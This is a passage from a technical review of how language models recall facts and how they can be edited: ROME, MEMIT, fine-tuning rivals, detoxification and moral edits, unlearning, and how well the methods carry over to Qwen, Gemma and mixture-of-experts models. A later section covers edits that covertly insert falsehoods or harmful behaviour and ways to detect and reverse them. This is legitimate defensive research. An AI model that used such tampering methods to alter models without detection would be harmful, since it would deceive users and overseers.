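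The comparison rule for CounterFact, by contrast, is too lenient. An edit passes as long as the old object remains more probable than the new one on neighbouring prompts, even if the model's answer changes completely. To measure how much change goes undetected, Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in one MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight MEMIT puts on old memories. They compared the usual score with a direct one, the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model's top next token stays the same after editing.

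| λ | Comparison rule | Same top token as before |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting, the loss under the comparison rule is 1.6 points, but almost a quarter of the top predictions have changed, and on zsRE more than half have. Some of these changes are harmless, such as from "the" to "a", so the direct score is probably too strict as a measure of lost knowledge. It ranks methods more consistently, though. The order of ten editors by this score was nearly the same on both data sets, whereas their order by the standard scores was close to random. The direct score also separates MEMIT from AlphaEdit, which score almost equally under the comparison rule (87.7% and 87.2%) but keep 76.8% and 71.2% of the top tokens. However, all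 the facts were inserted at once, and AlphaEdit's main strength is repeated editing.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test how editing affects a model on inputs beyond written prompts. They take 2,000 CounterFact prompts and add random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. Then they compare the final hidden states before and after editing, where a score of 100 means that both point in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 67.7, MEMIT 65.3 and ROME 54.1. They also add a term to the editing objective that penalises changes in the model's predictions on these noisy prompts.

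The right score is unclear, because the model may still process a slightly noisy version of "Space Needle" as the Space Needle, in which case the edit should carry over and change the hidden state. Noise also produces inputs unlike any real text, which was the objection to using it in causal tracing. The scores are more useful for comparing editors than for judging how much unrelated knowledge an editor has damaged.

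The most common side effect is on other facts about the edited subject, and neither change to the scoring covers it. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject, whereas *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* tested other properties of the edited subject. After MEMIT edits, three models ranked the new object above the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% without an edit. For ROME the range was 51% to 67%. The low relation specificity in RippleEdits is consistent with this. As with negated prompts, the key does not depend on the text after the subject, so the layer pushes towards "Paris" in every question about the Space Needle.

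The paper traces part of this to the high learning rate used in the search for the target state, which most later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. It produces vectors far longer than normal ones, even after the usual limit on their length. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the problem more than MEMIT-LTI did, a method that adds three constraints to address it.

### Careful fine-tuning as a rival

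The early papers compared ROME and MEMIT with weak fine-tuning baselines, which made both methods look better than they might have otherwise. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) changed the fine-tuning by computing the loss only on the new object, not on the words of the prompt, and by adding two kinds of training examples, the edited prompts with random text in front and other facts that should stay unchanged. The scores below are harmonic means of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

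| Setting | Fine-tuning | Specialised editor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | 86.5 | 85.8 (MEMIT) |
| GPT-J, 10,000 zsRE edits | 62.0 | 50.8 (MEMIT) |
| GPT-2 XL, single CounterFact edits | 83.1 | 89.2 (ROME) |
| GPT-2 XL, single zsRE edits | 51.4 | 47.9 (ROME) |

When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, the first score rose to 91.1. But the extra facts come from the same data set as the test, which may make the method look better than it is. In the 10,000-edit zsRE run, the fine-tuned model's specificity was 35.6%, above the unedited model's 27.0%, so training had evidently improved the model at this type of question as well as preserving old answers. The fine-tuned model also wrote very repetitive text after the CounterFact edits, with a fluency score of 352.0 against MEMIT's 619.9. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised fluency to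 609.2 but lowered the edit score by 1.7 points.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the order in which editing researchers usually train on facts also handicaps fine-tuning. They train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return, whereas normal training goes through the whole set many times. With 1,000 zsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B, switching to the normal order raised the efficacy of FT-M from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. For AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices, efficacy rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Also training on several facts at a time reduced the harm to general ability.

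They also tried 160 places in LLaMA-3-8B, and nearly every one gave almost perfect efficacy, as one would expect if a fact doesn't have to be written in one particular place. In that model, their final method trains only the down-projection at layer 22, far above the layers that MEMIT edits. They report that the method outperforms the best competing method by 33.72% on average and handles 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion weights without loss of general ability.

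The comparison with sequential editors is not quite like for like, because this kind of fine-tuning needs all the facts together. When a new fact arrives, Yang and colleagues propose adding it to the stored set and retraining, whereas a locate-and-edit method can write it from a running sum. For a large set of known corrections, though, well-tuned fine-tuning is at least as good as MEMIT. For single edits, the evidence favours ROME, which did better than fine-tuning on CounterFact and beat it by 16 to 48 points in the chat test. The chat test used a simple form of fine-tuning, so ROME's lead over the improved versions may be smaller.

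### Which other beliefs should change?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows what consequences an edit should have, although every test of consequences assumes that somebody does. Philosophers have studied for decades how a rational person should revise beliefs, but they haven't agreed on a method. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, either one could have changed nationality, or both. If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should adjust the probability that the species is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right adjustment also depends on what the model believed before, which editing tests don't measure. An instruction such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source or explanation of how it came to be true.

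Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world so that they could judge edits against a definite standard. In this world, a person's place of study makes certain occupations more likely, and similar rules link other properties. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gives the exact probability that every related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so vague test questions alone don't explain the poor results on the consequences of edits.

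One reply is that an editor need not revise beliefs. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a language model is more like a database, where the people who enter the data are responsible for keeping it consistent. A developer who wants a chatbot to name the current prime minister needs to change only one association, and can update the prime minister's spouse with a second edit. The disagreement among philosophers about Obama and Trudeau doesn't matter for such uses.

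This is a reasonable defence of editing as a tool for small corrections, but it has limits. The question of who the prime minister is married to has a definite answer, as do most questions in MQuAKE, so the lack of a general standard does not excuse failures there. Writing each consequence separately is also practical only when there are few of them. Moving Rome to France, for example, would change the country of every building in the city. Most importantly, the defence requires the edited association to be narrow. An edit that gives the Space Needle a new city but also makes "Paris" the most likely answer to who designed it does not meet that requirement.

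## From editing facts to editing other behaviour

ROME and MEMIT need a subject, such as "Space Needle", whose last token gives nearly the same key in different sentences, and a short target, such as "Paris", to guide the search for the value. Most facts supply both, but other kinds of behaviour fit these requirements less well. A relation such as "located in" belongs to no particular subject, and a common-sense judgement depends on a whole sentence. A disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, should appear in replies to many different prompts, and no single word expresses it. Researchers have tried to edit all of these, some by extending the key-value method and others by fine-tuning one chosen layer.

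### Judgements and relations

Common-sense questions seldom have one right answer. An apple can be green, red or yellow, so a test that expects a single word would reject good answers. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, therefore asked GPT-2 models to label short statements as true or false, such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Furnishings make noise" (false). This gives the edit a short target again, but it doesn't determine which token the key should come from. They adapted MEMIT to take the key from the last token of the subject, the verb or the object, and chose the layers using a validation set.

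These edits write genuine key-value pairs, but GPT-2 XL needed ordinary fine-tuning first. Without it, accuracy was about 51%, close to guessing, and causal tracing found no pattern. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 77% on the PEP3k data set and 74% on 20Q. Tracing then showed strong effects in early feed-forward layers, lower than the layers that matter for facts. Tracing may therefore have located the newly trained skill rather than any common sense the model had before.

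Gupta and colleagues then used either editing or more fine-tuning to correct the model on the statements it still got wrong. In the table, F1 is an overall accuracy score, and "new errors" is the share of correct judgements that became wrong after the repair.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | PEP3k F1 | Errors fixed | New errors | 20Q F1 | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 76.5 | – | – | 75.8 | – | – |
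| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.9 | 98.9 | 55.3 | 48.0 | 88.6 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at its best test score | 80.9 | 50.8 | 9.8 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Edit, key from subject | 84.7 | 77.2 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 65.7 | 6.9 |
| Edit, key from verb | 91.9 | 88.3 | 7.0 | 79.0 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
| Edit, key from object | 86.7 | 72.8 | 9.0 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 8.2 |

The best edit beats the better form of fine-tuning by about 11 points on both sets. If the edit is chosen by its validation results, however, the choice on 20Q is the subject, and the lead there falls to 9 points.

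The edits generalised much less well than these scores suggest. Verb edits on PEP3k raised accuracy on paraphrases from 33.6% to only 37.4%, and changed about 42% of the judgements that should have stayed the same. The results for synonyms show why. When a synonym replaced the object, 71.1% of judgements were right, but when one replaced the verb, only 34.5% were. The key at "absorbs" doesn't depend on the word after it, so "Soil absorbs grease" produces the same key as "Soil absorbs oil", but "Soil consumes oil" doesn't. For the same reason, the edited layer can't distinguish "Soil absorbs oil" from "Soil absorbs fire" at the verb.

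This problem is more severe when editing a relation. In *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, Li, Chen and Wang (2024) used prompts that ask "what is the relation between" two things in a quoted sentence, and gave ROME the word "relation" as its subject. One edit changed the answer for an airport and Manchester from "place served by transport hub" to "member of political party". This is also a true key-value edit. They compared layer 5, which their traces favoured, with ROME's usual layer 17 on 560 test items.

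On the edited prompt, the new relation became more likely than the old one in 99.8% of cases at layer 5 and in all cases at layer 17. On rephrased prompts the figures were 41.1% and 40.7%, compared with 39.3% for the unedited model. Li and colleagues conclude that early layers are better for editing relations, but on the rephrased prompts the layers differed by only two items out of 560, and neither edit had much effect. One of the rephrasings begins "describe the relationship of", so it lacks the word "relation", which supplied the key. A more basic problem is that "relation" comes before the airport and the city in the prompt, so its key is the same whichever two things the question is about. The edit therefore probably pushes the model towards "member of political party" for all of them. It changes the model's response to one word in a question without changing how the model represents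 the relation itself.

### Dispositions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, set out to make models refuse harmful requests even when the user adds text designed to get around their safety training. They left ROME and MEMIT out of the comparison because both need an explicit entity to edit. Their own method, DINM, works in two steps:

1. It runs the model on a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and picks the layer where the two hidden states are furthest apart.
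2. It trains that layer's down-projection by gradient descent to make the safe reply more likely. A second term in the loss discourages changes to the answer to an unrelated question.

DINM also appends a sentence to every request, telling the model to give a correct answer if the request is reasonable. DINM fine-tunes one chosen matrix with a single request as its training example, without using a key or solving an equation for the weights.

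Wang and colleagues tested it by combining 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts. On questions and attacks that differed from the training example, the average share of safe replies rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral-7B. An earlier form of single-layer fine-tuning reached 74.0% and 57.4%, respectively. The next table shows the contribution of each component, with averages that also include the request used for training.

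| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Appended sentence, no training | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Training, no appended sentence | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Both, at a random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| Both, at the chosen layer | 88.6 | 96.6 |

The appended sentence alone accounts for about half of the total gain. The choice of layer also matters, especially in Mistral, where training a random layer did worse than no training. But a random layer is a weak baseline, and the layers next to the chosen one might do as well.

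The edited models also became less useful. Mistral's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and its summaries got worse. The models tended to repeat themselves and sometimes refused harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model would typically apologise and say it had no opinions. The safety score counts refusals as successes, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more often in general.

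Moral conduct is an even broader target, but Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, expressed it as fact triples in two ways. In the first, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do in it. In the second, the subject is an action and the object is a moral judgement about it. For the first version, GPT-4.1 condensed each situation into a phrase such as "discussing group project contributions" and wrote a question containing that exact phrase. This gives ROME a fixed subject, so here too it writes a real key-value pair. The comparison also included a form of fine-tuning (FT-M) and in-context editing.

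The test set has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing collections. In nine open-weight models, ROME and fine-tuning steered replies towards better or worse conduct more reliably than in-context editing. The question repeats the subject phrase, so the result is weak evidence that a model would act differently if the same situation were described in other words.

A single edit also shifted the models' accuracy on other moral questions, which Huang and colleagues present as evidence that editing can change a model's overall moral alignment. If the edit were to a fact, the same result would count as poor specificity. It also conflicts with their definition of the task, which requires replies outside the edited set to stay the same. One possible cause is that the key for a phrase ending in a common word like "contributions" overlaps more with ordinary text than a name's key does.

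General abilities seemed almost unaffected. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8%, and its accuracy on a logical inference test fell by less than one point. The fourth test, school mathematics, is less informative because its scoring may have been unable to detect damage. The unedited model scored 99.6%, which is implausibly high for a model of this size instructed to give only the answer.

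### Which layers adapt to which kind of learning

If facts and dispositions need different methods, they may also need different layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared five kinds of learning in Llama-3.1-8B: new words, facts, rules of behaviour, causal rules and procedures. They trained small added matrices (LoRA) in the early, middle or late layers, or in all layers. This is fine-tuning, and the matrices affect attention as well as feed-forward layers. For each kind of learning, they measured whether the model learned the examples, applied what it had learned to new cases, and avoided applying it where it was not relevant.

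The model learned new words most easily in early layers, where it gave the right answer 97.2% of the time, but these words carried over poorly to new cases. It applied facts correctly to new cases 20.4% of the time when it learned them in early layers, 63.1% in late layers, and 82.0% in all layers together. For rules of behaviour, it learned the required action slightly better in late layers than in middle layers, but it was 21.6 percentage points better in middle layers at withholding the action when the rule didn't apply. Of the three restricted ranges, middle layers were best for carrying causal rules and procedures over to new cases.

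In all five model families tested, late layers worked better than early ones for facts, and middle layers showed better restraint. The choice of model still explained more of the variation in the results (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). The preference for late layers doesn't contradict MEMIT's use of lower ones, because MEMIT writes at the subject's last token, whereas LoRA changes how every token is processed.

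The restraint result is the most useful one for dispositions. A layer chosen because training there quickly produces refusals may be a poor place to teach a model when not to refuse. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati used simple artificial rules, so it is not yet known whether this holds for safety training.

### Removing a fact instead of replacing it

An edit that makes a model answer "Paris" may leave "Seattle" recoverable by other means. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of layers affects how thoroughly an edit removes a fact. They used facts about which sport an athlete plays, in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the layers that look up the sport, they trained simple classifiers to read it from the hidden states and noted where accuracy rose steeply. This happened between layers 2 and 8, similar to the range MEMIT edits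 in GPT-J.

They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward weights in these layers, with a loss that also protects other facts and ordinary text. Like DINM, this method fine-tunes a chosen location and uses no key-value equation. The table covers models trained to forget every basketball player's sport. It shows how often they still gave the right answer on the training prompt and in a multiple-choice format, along with their MMLU scores.

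| Weights trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Chosen by attribution patching (a fast approximation of tracing) | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

Models that seem to have forgotten a fact completely can thus still give the answer when the question has a different format. Editing the fact-lookup layers works best, but training all the weights comes fairly close. The gap was larger when Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. In the multiple-choice test, editing the fact-lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the other choices of weights to edit.

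They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the locations selected by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the fact-lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the traced models, because causal tracing had mostly picked later components, which extract the fact for the answer. But models edited by training all weights, or even random ones, did about as well on the retraining test as those edited at the fact-lookup layers. With CounterFact facts, no model recovered more than 7%, so that test could not separate the methods.

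This qualifies the finding by Hase and colleagues that localisation doesn't help editing, because they measured only whether an edit succeeds. The choice of layers does seem to affect whether the old fact survives elsewhere in the model. Guo and colleagues agree with them, though, that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit.

### Detecting and reversing edits

Edits can insert falsehoods or harmful behaviour as easily as corrections, so it helps to be able to detect and undo them. Anyone who has the original weights can do both by comparing the files and restoring the old matrix. Both are harder without the originals. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that a small classifier could detect facts edited with ROME or MEMIT, but that the edits were difficult to reverse.

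*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gets further by using the fact that ROME's update is a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. In the GPT models, ROME pushed more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, which made the rows of the edited matrix much more alike. In GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose more than 175-fold for one relation. This sign was absent in Llama 3, because about half the rows moved each way. A second test removes the largest rank-one pieces of a matrix step by step and counts how many different continuations the model gives to random Wikipedia text. The average was 2.46 for edited GPT-J and 1.37 for the original. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36.

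The paper's tracing method, EditScope, recovers the new object from the edited matrix without any prompt about the fact. It feeds the model a fixed meaningless input, inserts one edited matrix after another, and trains other weights in the model to output each edit's new object. After training on 600 edits, it identified the object of unseen ROME edits with 99.4% accuracy in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. However, making the 600 training examples seems to require the original matrix or a close copy, and someone who has either could use it to undo the edit.

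The paper's method reverses edits by removing the largest pieces, and it needs no training. The table shows the highest share of cases in which the model again predicted the same next token as the original model.

| Edit | Model | Largest pieces removed | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 12 | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 54 | 74.8% |
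| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 33 | 54.9% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2,162 | 64% |

AlphaEdit's updates are much less prominent in the matrix, and EditScope named their objects less than 3% of the time. The best number of pieces to remove also varies widely, and a defender without the original model has no direct way to find it. In most of these cases, the edited answer disappeared more often than the original one came back. In Qwen2.5, for example, at the setting in the table, the model still gave the ROME-edited answer in 26.1% of cases and neither answer in about 11%.

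Removing the largest pieces also undoes every edit at once, including useful corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse only the edits to chosen facts, assuming another method has already identified those facts as edited. They split each large piece into its two vectors and learn a factor between 0 and 1 for every entry, so they can shrink some entries and keep others. Training pushes the model's answers about the chosen facts towards those of a reference model without the large pieces, and penalises changes at tokens other than the subject's last one.

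After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, this method kept 74% of the answers to the edits that were meant to stay. Removing the pieces wholesale kept 21%. A simpler method, which edits the chosen facts a second time, kept 85%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits remain separable as long as their number is moderate.

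## Transfer to other left-to-right transformers

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J supplied most of the early evidence about where to edit and how well edits work. Newer language models also generate text from left to right, but their layers differ from those of the two older models in several ways. Saying that locate-and-edit methods transfer to a newer model can mean any of three things:

- Same site: the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name play the causal role in recall that they play in GPT-2 XL.
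- Same algebra: the model contains a matrix that turns a key into a value, so the update formulas still apply.
- Same success: edits score as well as they did in the older models.

Causal tracing results, the editing algebra and edit success can each carry over to another model without the others. Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed even in layers with weak causal traces, so a successful edit is little evidence of where the model stores a fact. MEMIT uses the same algebra in GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B, but its efficacy after 2,000 edits was far lower in LLaMA3-8B.

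### Parallel attention and gated layers

The table shows how the feed-forward layer's input u, key k and output m differ between model families. As before, h_prev is the previous layer's hidden state and a is the attention output.

| Model | Input u | Key k | Output m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | norm(h_prev + a) | σ(W_in u) | W k |
| GPT-J | norm(h_prev) | σ(W_in u) | W k |
| LLaMA, Qwen | norm(h_prev + a) | (W_up u) ⊙ σ(W_gate u) | W k |
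| Gemma 2 | norm(h_prev + a) | (W_up u) ⊙ σ(W_gate u) | norm(W k) |

Because GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, a layer's attention output can affect keys only in later layers. At layer 3 (counting from 0), where MEMIT starts editing GPT-J, the key reflects three layers of attention instead of four, as it would if they ran in sequence. This could matter for a long name if attention has not yet combined information from all its tokens, but W still maps k to v, and the formulas stay the same.

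LLaMA and Qwen models use gated feed-forward layers, which have two input matrices, W_gate and W_up. The key is k = σ(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If W_up u is (2, −1) and σ(W_gate u) is (0.5, 3), the key is (1, −3). In GPT-2, σ never returns a value much below zero, so a neuron can add its column of W to the output but hardly subtract it. In the gated example, the second neuron subtracts three times its column. The per-neuron reading therefore has to account for two input rows per neuron and activations of either sign. The linear reading still holds because it takes k as given, and the ROME and MEMIT formulas apply as before.

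AlphaEdit's edits carried over to paraphrases almost as often in LLaMA3-8B, which has gated keys, as in GPT-J. The results therefore give little sign that gating makes keys more sensitive to wording. It could in principle, because each entry of a gated key is the product of two factors. If a paraphrase lowers both factors by 10%, the entry falls by 19%.

### Normalisation after the feed-forward layer

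Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state:

m = c ⊙ (W k) / rms(W k)

Here rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries and c is a list of learned scales. Changing W can change the direction of the layer's contribution but has little effect on its length. In the earlier example, W returns (1, 1) for the new key and the target is (1, 3). If every scale is 1, no matrix W can make the layer add (1, 3). Editing W to return (1, 3) makes the layer add (0.45, 1.34), because the normalisation divides by 2.24.

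This matters more for MEMIT than for ROME. ROME's insertion formula needs no change if the search for v* overwrites the vector that W returns, before normalisation. The normalisation is then part of the rest of the model, and gradient descent takes it into account. MEMIT, however, searches for a whole hidden state and derives from it the change that the layer should make, so the result is in the units of m and not of W k. For a small change δ to W k, the layer's output changes by approximately

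(c / rms(W k)) ⊙ δ⊥

where δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to W k. An editor that adds MEMIT's requested change directly to W k therefore writes the wrong amount, and loses the part that points along the existing output. MEMIT would partly correct the error, because it measures the remaining gap again after each layer, but no later edit can correct the last layer.

Edits to Gemma 2 work in practice. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reproduced causal tracing and MEMIT's main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, writing up to 10,000 facts into the model. They edited layers 3 to 10, where freezing the feed-forward outputs did the most damage relative to freezing attention. This supports editing at a similar site to the one in GPT-J. They don't mention the extra normalisation when describing the reproduction, so it is unclear whether a version of MEMIT corrected for it would do better.

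They mainly wanted to use edits to find out which internal features belong to a fact. They replaced the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates those layers with features people can read, and compared its active features before and after an edit. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, new features appeared at the end of the name in layers 7 to 10, as expected, because MEMIT had changed the weights there. The changes in later layers are more informative. A feature promoting "Italy" appeared at the same token in layer 17, and features for Paris disappeared at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25. Features for ancient Rome and the papacy also appeared, so Gemma's later layers represented the new value as more than a single word. However, the transcoder was built for the unedited model and approximated the edited one less well on the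 edited prompts.

### Does Qwen recall facts through attention?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* presents the strongest challenge to the idea that these models all recall facts at the same site. It compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were smaller Qwen and LLaMA models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact facts that it recalled correctly, added noise to the subject, and then restored the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Restoration had its largest effects mostly in early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention also had strong effects in Qwen models and their DeepSeek versions.

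A second experiment, based on Meng and colleagues' freezing test, produced a different result. The table shows how much of a restored state's effect disappeared when the team froze layers of one type, choosing those where the effects had been most concentrated.

| Model | Attention frozen | Feed-forward frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
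| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen looks much like LLaMA, and attention matters less than it does in GPT-2 XL. The team attributes this to information bypassing the blocked attention layers, so they used a harsher test, adapted from Geva and colleagues. They set the attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were still close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, removing early feed-forward outputs caused the large drop in this count. In most Qwen models, removing early attention outputs also caused a large drop.

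Not every model fits the division between families. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in this test, and the 7B DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. But the DeepSeek models generally resembled the models they started from, which suggests that the pattern arises before the final stages of training.

None of the causes the team examined explains why early attention matters more in Qwen. It remained more important when they repeated the restoration experiment with 100 single-token subjects, so the need to assemble names of several tokens does not explain the difference. The width of the feed-forward layer does not explain it either, since LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider layers than Qwen-2.5-1.5B but relies on them for recall. The number of attention heads varies from 336 to 1,920 among models that show the Qwen pattern. LLaMA and Qwen use the same form of attention, in which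 several heads share keys and values, and have vocabularies of similar size.

These experiments do not show that Qwen stores facts in attention weights. Attention's output at the subject's last token includes a contribution from that token itself. Restoring this output in a noisy run therefore gives the later feed-forward layers clean information about which subject the prompt names, and setting it to zero removes that information. Both would change the answer even if attention only identified the subject and feed-forward layers supplied every fact. This division of roles would also explain the table, because once a restored state identifies the subject, the model no longer needs early attention to do so but still needs the feed-forward layers to look up the fact.

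### Editing attention and feed-forward layers together

The cross-architecture study recommends targeting attention more than feed-forward layers when editing Qwen models, but it includes no editing experiments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, tried editing both. They first traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found two sites: feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, mainly at the subject's last token, and attention in about the first five layers.

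Their method, IntAttn-Edit, uses the fact that attention also ends in a matrix. If k_attn is the combined output of the attention heads, then a = W_o k_attn, so W_o can serve as a linear memory with its own keys and values. The method calculates a MEMIT-style update for each kind of matrix and scales the two:

Ŵ = W + (1 − α)Δ_ff and Ŵ_o = W_o + αΔ_attn

The factor α is attention's share of the total restoration effect, summed over layers. It was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the edited model produced the new answer on zsRE.

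| Edits in one batch | Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B, both edited | Mistral-7B, MEMIT | Mistral-7B, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| 300 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 87.8 |
| 500 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 83.6 | 86.2 |

Editing attention as well as feed-forward layers helps a little. MEMIT, which edits only feed-forward layers, does better in Qwen than in Mistral, and the gain from adding attention is no larger in Qwen overall, although Qwen's α is three times as high. This is not what one would expect if attention held many of Qwen's facts. Liu and colleagues argue that editing only feed-forward layers leaves outdated knowledge behind in attention. Their scores don't test this directly, because they measure whether the new answer appears, not whether the old one is recoverable.

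Other feed-forward edits to Qwen have also worked well, including the run of 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B that ended with 91.3% efficacy. These results are compatible with an important role for early attention. For an edit to work, the key at the edited layer must identify the subject, and later layers must be able to use the new value. Even if attention in Qwen's first five layers largely identifies the subject, an editor can still write the fact into the feed-forward layers just above them.

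Researchers could test this explanation directly by writing a new fact into Qwen's feed-forward layers and then setting early attention to zero. If the model stopped giving the new answer, this would show that removing attention can disrupt a fact known to be stored elsewhere. Losing an original fact in the same way would then be weak evidence that attention stores it.

### Many memories and a router

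Mixture-of-experts models differ even more from GPT-2. Each of their feed-forward layers contains many small gated networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion weights are active for any one token. GPT-OSS-20B uses four of its 32 experts per layer.

For an input u, the router gives expert n the score e_n · u, where e_n is a learned vector. It keeps the highest-scoring experts and applies softmax to their scores to obtain weights g_n that sum to one. The other experts get a weight of zero. The layer's output is

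m = Σ_n g_n W_n k_n

Each expert computes its own key k_n and has its own down-projection W_n, so the layer consists of many linear memories. They can still be written as one. Put the weighted keys g_n k_n end to end in a long vector ψ, and the matrices side by side:

m = [W₁ W₂ … W_N] ψ

The algebra therefore transfers as long as the router's choices stay fixed. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe three practical problems.

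The most obvious problem is the amount of computation. With 128 experts, ψ is 128 times as long as one expert's key, so inverting the corresponding matrix takes about two million times as much work.

Experts are also coupled, because the model adds up their weighted outputs. If the router gave two experts weights of 0.75 and 0.25, an editor that changed only the second would have to change its output by four times the requested amount. The whole edit would be lost if a paraphrase led the router to replace that expert with another.

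The third problem, routing shift, arises in later layers. An edit that changes a later router's input by δu changes each expert's score by e_n · δu. Even a small change can displace an expert that was barely selected, sending the token through a different memory.

### Which experts carry a fact?

A site in a mixture-of-experts model could be a whole layer, a group of experts or a single expert. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to distinguish these in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject, restored a layer's output at the last token of the prompt, and measured how much this recovered the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts, then tested that choice on another 128.

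In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single expert in the chosen layer, layer 44, accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. Restoring that expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect, so restoring just any output at the right place isn't enough. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the chosen expert did worse than other active experts in the same layer, but the two experts the router had picked did better together than other pairs. Recall of a fact can thus depend partly on one expert or only on a combination of experts.

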